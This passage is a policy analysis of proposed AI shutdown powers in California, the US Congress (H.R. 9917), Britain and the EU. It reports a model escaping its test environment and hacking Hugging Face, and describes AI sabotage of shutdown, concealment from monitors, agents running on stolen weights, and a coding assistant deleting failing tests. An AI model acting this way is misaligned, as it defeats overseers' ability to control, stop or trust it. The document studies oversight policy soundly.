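To run such a test, the company and the regulator have to agree on which copies of the model count, how long the shutdown may take and what "stopped" means, all of which a declaration can leave vague. For example, the regulator has to decide whether the company passes if a customer's agents are still sending emails on instructions they received before the shutdown.

Developers also have to choose how realistic to make the test. Stopping a spare copy with no users is easy and safe, but it gives little idea of what would happen if the model were shut down during a busy working day. Stopping the live model would be far more informative, but it would interrupt the people the law is supposed to protect. A developer could compromise by shutting down one region at a quiet hour, or by using the retirement of an old model as a drill. Retirement would be a good test of whether the company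 can find every copy, but it would reveal less about an emergency because customers would have had months to move to another model.

A successful test soon goes out of date because developers change their hardware, sign contracts with new cloud companies and connect their models to new products. Any of these changes can create a copy that last year's procedure would miss. Newsom took account of this in his September order by asking about verification "on an ongoing basis".

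The result also depends on the auditor's independence, because an auditor who does not need the developer's goodwill can more easily report that a shutdown failed. Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Under two recommendations listed by Lost Coast Outpost, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise, and it would consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them.

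Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for independent verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first steps under a related law on AI auditors. If a shutdown law took effect before those dates, developers might have to perform their demonstrations for organisations that the state had not yet approved.

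Even a thorough demonstration would not cover downloaded copies, but users who depend on the model could learn a good deal by taking part. A hospital that loses its scheduling software for an hour during an announced test finds out whether its paper rota still works, and can fix any problems before a real order arrives.

### Reactions

The praise came quickly, much of it publicized by the governor's own office. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) drew on two pieces from that office and quoted only supporters. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI thought Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the proposals became law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers.

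Some of the supporters had already worked for such rules or had a professional interest in them. Thomas Woodside, who urged the legislature to act at once, co-founded Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, also wanted immediate action, and the recommendations would create a lot of auditing. Their judgment may well be right, but their approval was predictable and does not show that earlier opponents have changed their minds.

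Anthropic's response was friendly but narrower. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of issues such as the independent evaluation of models. Cuéllar had helped lead the group behind the 2025 report, which also favoured outside assessment. His statement should not count as support for the shutdown power, because a company can welcome evaluators and still object to an official who can take its main product offline.

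The best civil-liberties criticism came a month before the recommendations. Frazier (2026) warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. The November proposal is open to this objection because it would let officials act against systems they consider dangerous. A governor could in principle use the same power against a model whose answers had embarrassed the state, and justify it as a precaution.

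Allowing shutdown orders only after a disaster would avoid that abuse but defeat much of their purpose. If officials had good evidence that a model was helping somebody prepare a biological weapon, few people would want them to wait until the weapon existed. A bill could instead address part of Frazier's worry by listing the kinds of harm that justify an order and requiring officials to publish their evidence once it is safe. The condition that a company must first have refused to act would also help if legislators define refusal tightly.

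Governor-elect Xavier Becerra's position has shifted the most. On the day of Newsom's September order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Becerra, a Democrat, nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, including two of the requirements Newsom wanted. After winning the election, Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". His pledge matters more than Newsom's endorsement because he takes office in January and would be the one to sign a bill.

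### No bill yet

As of 5 December 2026 there is no bill, because legislators cannot introduce one until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Any part of the proposed power, including its trigger and any role for the courts, could change in drafting, as SB 1047's shutdown clause did several times in 2024.

An ordinary bill would also be slow. If Becerra signed one in autumn 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, but that requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. AVERI suggested that Newsom call a special session or use the powers he already has.

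Newsom has meanwhile called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states could exceed.

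## The federal AI Kill Switch Act

When Newsom made that appeal, the U.S. Congress already had a shutdown bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect computer networks, power grids and other essential services.

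The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) links the bill to two events of that summer. In June, an export-control order took two Anthropic models offline. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The sponsors promised that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but its wording makes that doubtful in both cases.

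### Which companies and models count

The bill would apply to an AI system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud computing prices, as determined by the Secretary. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no separate threshold for arithmetic operations and does not fix the price at the date when training began. Cloud computing tends to get cheaper, so a model that cost $120 million to train could fall below the threshold two years later while people are still using it. But "developed" is broader than "trained" and could cover the experiments and abandoned runs that come before a finished model.

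The duty applies only to a company that runs such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A company that builds on somebody else's model can meet these conditions, so the duty could fall on a cloud reseller or a big software firm as well as on the developer. The small hospital supplier in the earlier example would still have no duty.

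Because coverage depends on what a technology earned the previous year, new models could be exempt at first if each counts as a separate technology. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading its developer wouldn't need to be able to shut it down until January 2028, when the company might already have replaced it. A court could avoid this result by treating a company's successive models as one technology. The Secretary could probably also correct it, because the bill calls for a rule updating both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

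The duty would not apply to most developers of open-weight models. Publishing a file is not clearly a hosted service, and few companies earn $500 million from a model that anyone can download free. The Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, so a later rule might cover some of them. Lieu seems to have had other models in mind. He argued for quick passage in August in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), pointing to "advanced closed-weight models" that were already hacking companies.

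### What the bill requires and what the Secretary need only consider

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
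- shut the system down.

The third ability may be the most useful day to day. If criminals are using a model to scan hospital networks for weaknesses, the company could block that pattern of requests and leave the hospitals' own software running. Outside an emergency, however, the bill requires only that a company be able to suspend an account that the Secretary has identified, and contains no separate power to make it do so.

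The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention halting a training run, which SB 1047 expressly covered. It sets no time limit for a shutdown and, unlike California's November recommendations, wouldn't require a rehearsal. The agency must publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system within 180 days, but that deadline falls three months after the one for the binding rule. A company might therefore have to build its shutdown mechanism before seeing the official advice on how to build it.

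Most of the Act's provisions for softening a shutdown are in a list of things the Secretary "shall consider" when writing the rule. The list describes a graduated response to a credible risk, which it calls "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used for their 2023 plan. A company would first slow the model down, limit users' access or reduce the model's computing power, then disable a particular capability, and finally suspend the system or shut it down. It could also move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

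| Measure | What the bill demands |
|---|---|
| Stopping inference, ending access, suspending accounts, shutting down | The Secretary must require companies to be able to do it |
| Reporting a covered incident within 15 days | The Secretary must require it |
| Slowing a model or disabling one capability | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Moving dependent operations to a backup or earlier version | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
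| Avoiding disruption to critical infrastructure | The Secretary must consider the risk when writing the rule |
| Technical standards for a shutdown | The agency must publish them, but companies may ignore them |
| Rehearsing a shutdown | Nothing |
| Keeping a fallback at a hospital or bank | Nothing |

The duty to consider the milder measures has a little force, because American courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a factor that Congress told it to weigh. The Secretary would therefore have to give reasons for leaving those measures out, but with plausible reasons could issue a rule containing only the four abilities and the reporting duty. The sponsors' press release describes the act as requiring companies to be able to "throttle" a system and as establishing a graduated framework, but the act's text does not guarantee either.

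Backups should be required rather than just considered, because they are the only part of the bill that deals with how users would carry on after a shutdown. Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to summarise emergency calls. If the developer has kept last year's model running on a few machines, it can redirect the service's requests there within minutes. If it hasn't, the dispatchers go back to taking notes by hand, perhaps with fewer colleagues than they had before the service adopted the model. Keeping the old model ready costs money every month and earns nothing until an emergency, so many companies would probably not do it for every critical customer unless the rule required it.

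Going back to an earlier version of a model won't always be safe, since that version may share the fault that led to the shutdown. The developer also can't switch an ambulance service to manual work on its own. The service needs forms, radios and trained people to do that, and the bill places no duties on users.

The graduated list suits some emergencies better than others. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, while cases where a system works against the people trying to contain it call for measures that escalate step by step. An agent that is wrongly sending thousands of payments can do most of its damage before an official can act. The four abilities would let a company build an automatic cut-off for such cases, but the bill would not require one.

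### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
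- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires harm. If a model disabled the software that monitors it, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, which is surely the right time to act.

The definition of loss of control is so broad, though, that it could cover trivial faults. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that disobeys instructions in a power plant or gains access to its own weights without permission, but they do not limit the definition. A coding assistant asked to fix faulty software, for example, might delete the tests that reveal the fault so that the software appears to work. It would arguably have pursued a goal that nobody intended, and on a literal reading of the bill, its developer would have 15 days to report this to the government. A company with hundreds of millions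 of users might see this many times a day. An order has to be proportionate, so the Secretary could not lawfully shut down the model over such a fault, but the agency might have trouble finding the serious reports among the rest.

The bill's term "loss of control" also fits misuse poorly, because the model is doing exactly what a criminal asks. Misuse might still count, since the model is arguably pursuing a goal its developer never intended. If it doesn't count, the Secretary might have to wait until the criminal had killed 10 people or done $100 million of damage.

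This is why the bill is poorly suited to a case like the June order. As Lieu described it in August, officials had concluded that the two Anthropic models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents, and they were worried about what people might do with the models in future. In answer to those who think the government already has the powers it needs, Lieu argued that officials had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that had no risk thresholds and no intermediate steps. That is a good argument for a purpose-built law, but under this bill officials would still have needed the trade instrument unless a covered incident had already occurred. The bill includes "credible risk" in its list of things to consider, but not in the conditions for an emergency order.

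### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order may include any of the four required actions and must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

That test compares the order with the danger but doesn't mention the harm the order itself might do. The Secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the rule, perhaps years before a shutdown, but the bill doesn't repeat that duty for when the shutdown is ordered. A careful Secretary would consider the effect on hospitals anyway, and a court might interpret "proportionate" as requiring it.

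A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, tell operators and users about it and explain how it might affect them, but the bill does not require any notice to users before the order. The company must also confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The agency must then verify this by audit, inspection or examination of the system's records, a requirement stricter than anything in SB 1047.

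Suppose the order arrives at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the company asks at the last moment, the Secretary has until the following Monday to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill does not appear to make it wait for the Secretary's answer first, and under ordinary court procedure it could ask the judges to suspend the order while they consider the case.

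The bill gives people who use the model no say before an order is issued and no way to appeal it. If the company does not want to challenge the department that regulates it, its customers may have nobody to argue their side. The order has no expiry date. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

### What defiance would cost

After notice and a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the law, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher limit applies both to defying an order and to smaller failures, such as not notifying users.

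At the end of November 2026, The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, or roughly $137 million a day. The maximum daily fine for defying an order is less than 15% of a day's revenue. Over a full year, the fines would reach $7.3 billion.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the temptation, because an order might stop only one of OpenAI's models, and obeying it would save the company the cost of running that model. If the model brought in less than $20 million a day, the fine would exceed the revenue. A company that only just meets the bill's $500 million threshold has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, and the fine could be nearly fifteen times as much. A fixed fine could therefore ruin the smallest companies covered but be affordable for the largest, whose models the most people use. Setting the fine as a share of revenue would avoid this.

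A company can be taken to court as well as fined. The Secretary can refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief", even when a violation is only about to occur. That would normally include an injunction. A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can then raise the fines until it obeys, or jail the people responsible. Few executives would risk that to protect a week's sales, so court action is probably the stronger threat, though it takes longer than an order.

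If a company still refused, officials would have few good options. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could stop a system both quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. They would first have to find the machines, which could then keep running on backup generators or batteries at the site, as data centres did in two recent events after losing their grid connection. The researchers expect a government facing an uncooperative firm to end up in court, with cutting the power as a weak fallback.

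A clause near the end of the bill weakens the penalties further. It excuses a violation that is minor or results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a late report, but a failed shutdown mechanism is also a technical defect. If the Secretary orders a shutdown and a software fault keeps the copies on one cloud service running for three weeks, the company could argue that it has broken no law. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and they could prevent it by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

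### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face's data systems during internal testing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). An agent got out of its testing environment, reached the internet and broke in, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). OpenAI said the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", which means finding and using security weaknesses, but the testers did not intend the models to attack another company.

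The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent left that environment, since Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The government's argument is closer to common sense, but OpenAI's is reasonable given the bill's wording.

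The requirement that a model be offered to others is a greater obstacle. The bill covers a company only if it makes "such technology" available to third parties and earned $500 million from it in the previous year. DW described GPT-5.6 Sol as a pre-release model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also reported that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue. The government might still apply the bill to the incident through any other models involved that were already on sale, or by arguing that all of OpenAI's models are one technology. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had no duty under the bill to report the breach, and the Secretary could not have ordered anything.

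The bill's timing may explain the poor fit. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach made the bill urgent and drew attention to it, but the sponsors had probably settled most of the wording before they knew what had happened.

There is good reason to exclude tests, because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and a company might look less hard if it risked a federal order each time it succeeded. A narrower exclusion, such as one covering only conduct that stayed inside the test environment, would still protect that work. The bill would also need to cover models that a developer runs for itself, because a company may use its newest model internally for months before selling it.

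Even with both changes, an order would have added little to the response. OpenAI controlled the computers that ran the test and didn't need the government's permission to stop it, but it did need to notice the escape in time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. Companies are also experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the computing resources they need. Moran has separately introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, under which developers of the most advanced models would report security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages*).

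### Objections and replies

Some critics think the idea of a kill switch owes too much to films. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argued that a switch would not solve the problem its supporters fear and would create new dangers for essential infrastructure. They imagined an AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, so its owners can't get in to stop it. They want lawmakers to concentrate on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

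Their scenario is a strong objection to a switch that the AI can reach, but not to one outside its reach, such as a cloud company's account controls. The bill would allow either. Their preferred measures are all worthwhile, but OpenAI's breach happened during a test, which suggests that a developer needs a way to stop a system when other precautions fail.

One new danger is that an attacker could use a switch that reliably stops a model for every customer. Someone who stole the right engineer's credentials, or sent a convincing forgery of a government order, could cut off thousands of businesses whenever they chose. The switch becomes a more valuable target as hospitals and banks rely more on the model.

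An attacker with enough access could already shut down a hosted model, because any company that hosts one can turn off its own servers. Under the bill, the Secretary instructs the company and the company's staff carry out the shutdown, so officials have no direct control over the servers. The mandate could still make an attack easier if companies responded by replacing many scattered controls with a single fast one. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown, and confirming every order by a separate channel, would reduce the risk but delay the shutdown by a few minutes. The agency could include such precautions in its standards, which would be voluntary.

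Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned that kill-switch proposals in general leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is reasonably clear about who decides, because it names one official and a court. It is less clear about what would be shut off, because it never defines a shutdown. It is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, because its definition of loss of control could cover a misbehaving coding assistant but leave out the breach that made the bill famous.

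An official who decides to act must also work out how. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and their colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out what the official needs to know before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The answers vary by incident. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial service, while stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several companies to act together.

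The bill lets the Secretary send an order only to the covered company "at issue". If an escaped agent had rented machines from a cloud provider with less than $500 million in AI revenue, the Secretary could order the developer to stop its model, but could not use this power to make the provider switch off the machines. The order to the developer might be enough if the agent still depended on the developer's servers for its answers. But if the agent had taken a copy of the weights, it could keep running on the rented machines after the developer complied.

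### The Senate and the preemption dispute

On 16 September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance a similar proposal, his AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip its usual procedure, but a single objection prevents it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, a sympathetic account on a conservative website, wrote that Paul objected because of the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better.

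Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the bill the latest of several failed attempts to advance AI legislation in Congress. No senator except Paul had to take a position, so the episode is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote on a shutdown power. However, one determined senator can stop such a bill from passing there quickly.

Broader efforts also stalled that month. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. A Republican objection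 then stopped a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Much of the disagreement in Congress is about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The main House bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill, as introduced, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Developers would then face one set of rules instead of fifty, but states that thought the federal rules too weak could not impose stricter ones.

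Shutdown is not among the three areas. If Congress passed that version, California might still be able to order a model offline but no longer be able to require reports within 48 hours or tighten its rules on auditors. State officials would then have an emergency power without the information they need to decide when to use it.

Trahan moved away from that approach after the election. On 19 November she published an outline of what she called a "federal floor", under which federal law would override weaker state rules and leave more protective ones in place. She had not released a bill's text by the end of the month. Lieu similarly accepts that a good federal standard could replace some state laws, but would reject a bill that stopped states from going beyond it. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

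H.R. 9917 has no general preemption clause. It overrides state law only by exempting information that companies submit to the Secretary from freedom-of-information laws, both state and federal. If California adopts its own shutdown power, a company could therefore receive orders from both governments. If the Secretary told it to slow a model down and California told it to stop the model, it could obey both by stopping. The model would then be shut down everywhere, even if federal officials had chosen a slowdown to protect hospitals in other states.

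### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January, and calls the bill "a common sense idea". His office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed means of shutdown, although people may answer differently once a shutdown would interrupt their own bank or hospital.

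If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be in a better position to do so, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November, and they take control of the House and its agenda in January.

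## British and European powers: data centres and market withdrawal

The American proposals mostly make the company that developed a model or sells access to it responsible for halting it, although SB 1047 would also have given a shutdown switch to companies that rent out computing clusters. Britain and the European Union depend heavily on models from abroad, and their legislators have looked for other ways to stop them. A group of British MPs wanted a minister to be able to shut down the data centre where a model runs. EU law lets the European Commission make a developer withdraw a model from the European market.

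### The British amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would update the security duties of businesses that run essential services, such as power and water, and extend them to large data centres. In spring 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause, NC12, that would add "last-resort powers" for an AI emergency. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives.

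*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, after an attack or failure had compromised an important computer network. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had contributed to the compromise and that a catastrophe was reasonably likely to follow, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe loss of life.

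The minister could act before any deaths or damage, but only once a network had been compromised. The power would not apply if a model were helping somebody design a pathogen while every network was working normally. The AI system also had to be available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, which would exclude a model its developer was still testing, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

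NC12 covered preparation more thoroughly than the AI Kill Switch Act. Operators of data centres used for AI would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The secure channel would have made it harder for an attacker to forge an order, and the exercises might have revealed, for example, a hall that the operator could not isolate from the rest of the building. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

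Failing to make these preparations would have been a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offence, or was about to, officials could have closed the premises and turned systems off themselves, which is a more direct power than any in the American bill.

An operator could ask the High Court to vary or cancel the officials' action against a suspected offence and to order compensation, but the clause did not extend this right to the original shutdown order. An operator suspected of disobeying would therefore have had an express route to compensation that was unavailable to one that obeyed at once. The obedient operator could still have asked for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a minister acted lawfully, but that rarely leads to compensation.

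The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate. Even if MPs had passed the clause, it would only have allowed ministers to create these powers by regulation, so a government that opposed the powers could have chosen not to create them.

The Commons debated NC12 alongside many other amendments on 16 June (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026) and sent the bill to the Lords without it.

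### What else stops with a data centre

A data centre may hold the computers of hundreds of organisations. In many data centres, the operator supplies only space, power and cooling, and the tenants run their own machines. Such an operator can cut the power to a rack or a hall but may not know which machines are running which model. NC12 allowed a narrower order, against a single AI system, which such an operator might have found hard to obey. A cloud company, which runs its own servers, could obey it more easily.

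The UK government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, saying that their loss could severely affect essential services, national security or the functioning of the state (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Large-scale disruption of essential services was also one of the catastrophes that would have justified an order under NC12, so a minister who shut down a big London data centre might have caused the harm the order was meant to prevent.

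Suppose an AI company rents one hall of a data centre, while a hospital's patient records and a payment company's card system run in the others. An order against the whole building would stop all three. The records and card payments would stay offline until the operator had finished its report and repairs, even if only the AI company was at fault. NC12 did not require the minister to weigh that harm, warn the tenants or lift the order after a set time.

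The last-resort power also could not have closed small data centres, even ones with enough processors to run a frontier model, because NC12 borrowed the bill's definition, which excludes data centres below a threshold of electrical capacity. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) quotes the minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that capacity was a proxy for how essential a site is, and that the bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites serving essential services.

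In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed letting the communications regulator, Ofcom, add smaller data centres whose failure would do serious damage, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). This would cover a small site with important customers, but probably not one where a criminal was running a stolen model.

### The government's answer

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that he wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems and data centres, and called them a "vital safety net". The government refused on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). It argued that blocking a dangerous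 model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop the same system elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cited the BBC.

This is a good argument about most frontier models. If an agent using a model hosted in Virginia attacks a British water company, a minister could close every data centre in London without interrupting the model. The argument is weaker when part of the attack runs through Britain. If the agent's program runs on a rented server in Slough, turning off that server would stop the program, even though the model would still be answering requests.

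Ministers would seldom need to intervene in such cases, because an operator that learns its machines are attacking the water supply will usually turn them off without being told. If an operator refused, ministers might be able to use the bill's existing power to direct regulated businesses on national security grounds, which MPs discussed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). But that power doesn't include NC12's drills, so nobody would know beforehand whether the operator could comply.

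The government preferred to act on British users. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reported late amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. Under the text in the Lords list, a minister could order an organisation that provides essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product. The minister would have to consider the product a possible risk to national security and the order necessary and proportionate. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. The power could apply to a hosted AI model, since that is a service.

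Before giving such an order, ministers would have to specify the organisation, or its type, in regulations approved by both Houses. In an urgent case the regulations could take effect immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Ministers would also have to consult the organisation and the supplier, unless that was impractical or a security risk.

An order to do something, such as replacing software, must allow a reasonable time to comply. The text requires no such period for an order to stop using a service, so a minister could order an organisation to stop using a model immediately.

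Clement-Jones also proposed a power that would have let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, require a company to suspend or restrict a frontier system that failed the institute's safety standards and posed a material risk to essential networks. Because this power applied to the model rather than the data centre, using it would not have disrupted the data centre's other tenants. But officials would have had to write the standards first, and then enforce a suspension against a company that might have no staff or property in Britain.

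Ministers left room for further controls. A week before the refusal, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October the government proposed another amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent more of them, with detailed rules and consultation to follow.

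Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, was much more critical of what was apparently the same clause. Smith expected it to give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. If a British energy company used a foreign model, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers. Smith also objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, which is a fair complaint about such a broad power.

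### Withdrawing a model from the European market

The EU's AI Act borrows from product-safety law. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models and could cause serious harm across the EU.

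If a toaster is dangerous, a withdrawal stops its sale and a recall retrieves the ones already sold. European customers have no copy of a hosted model to return, so withdrawal and recall would both mean refusing their requests. The developer of an open-weight model would withdraw it by removing the file from its website, but could not recall downloaded copies. Free services are not exempt, because the definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* covers any commercial supply of a model, whether paid or free.

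The European Commission would normally reach this point in stages. Under *Article 91*, it can start by requesting documents, stating its purpose and setting a deadline. If the documents leave doubts about compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may then open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case under Article 93 (ai-act-law.eu). Many cases would probably end there, since a company would rather promise a better safeguard than lose its European customers.

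Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation only before the Commission requests measures against a systemic risk. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal without an evaluation, provided this is "necessary and appropriate". But the Commission would probably struggle to persuade a court that removing a widely used model without testing it first was proportionate.

The Commission can enforce a "request" by fining a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion. A fine at the AI Kill Switch Act's highest daily rate would take 75 days to reach that amount.

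National authorities handle most cases under the Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explained. A developer therefore would not receive different instructions about its model from Berlin and Paris, as it might from California and Washington.

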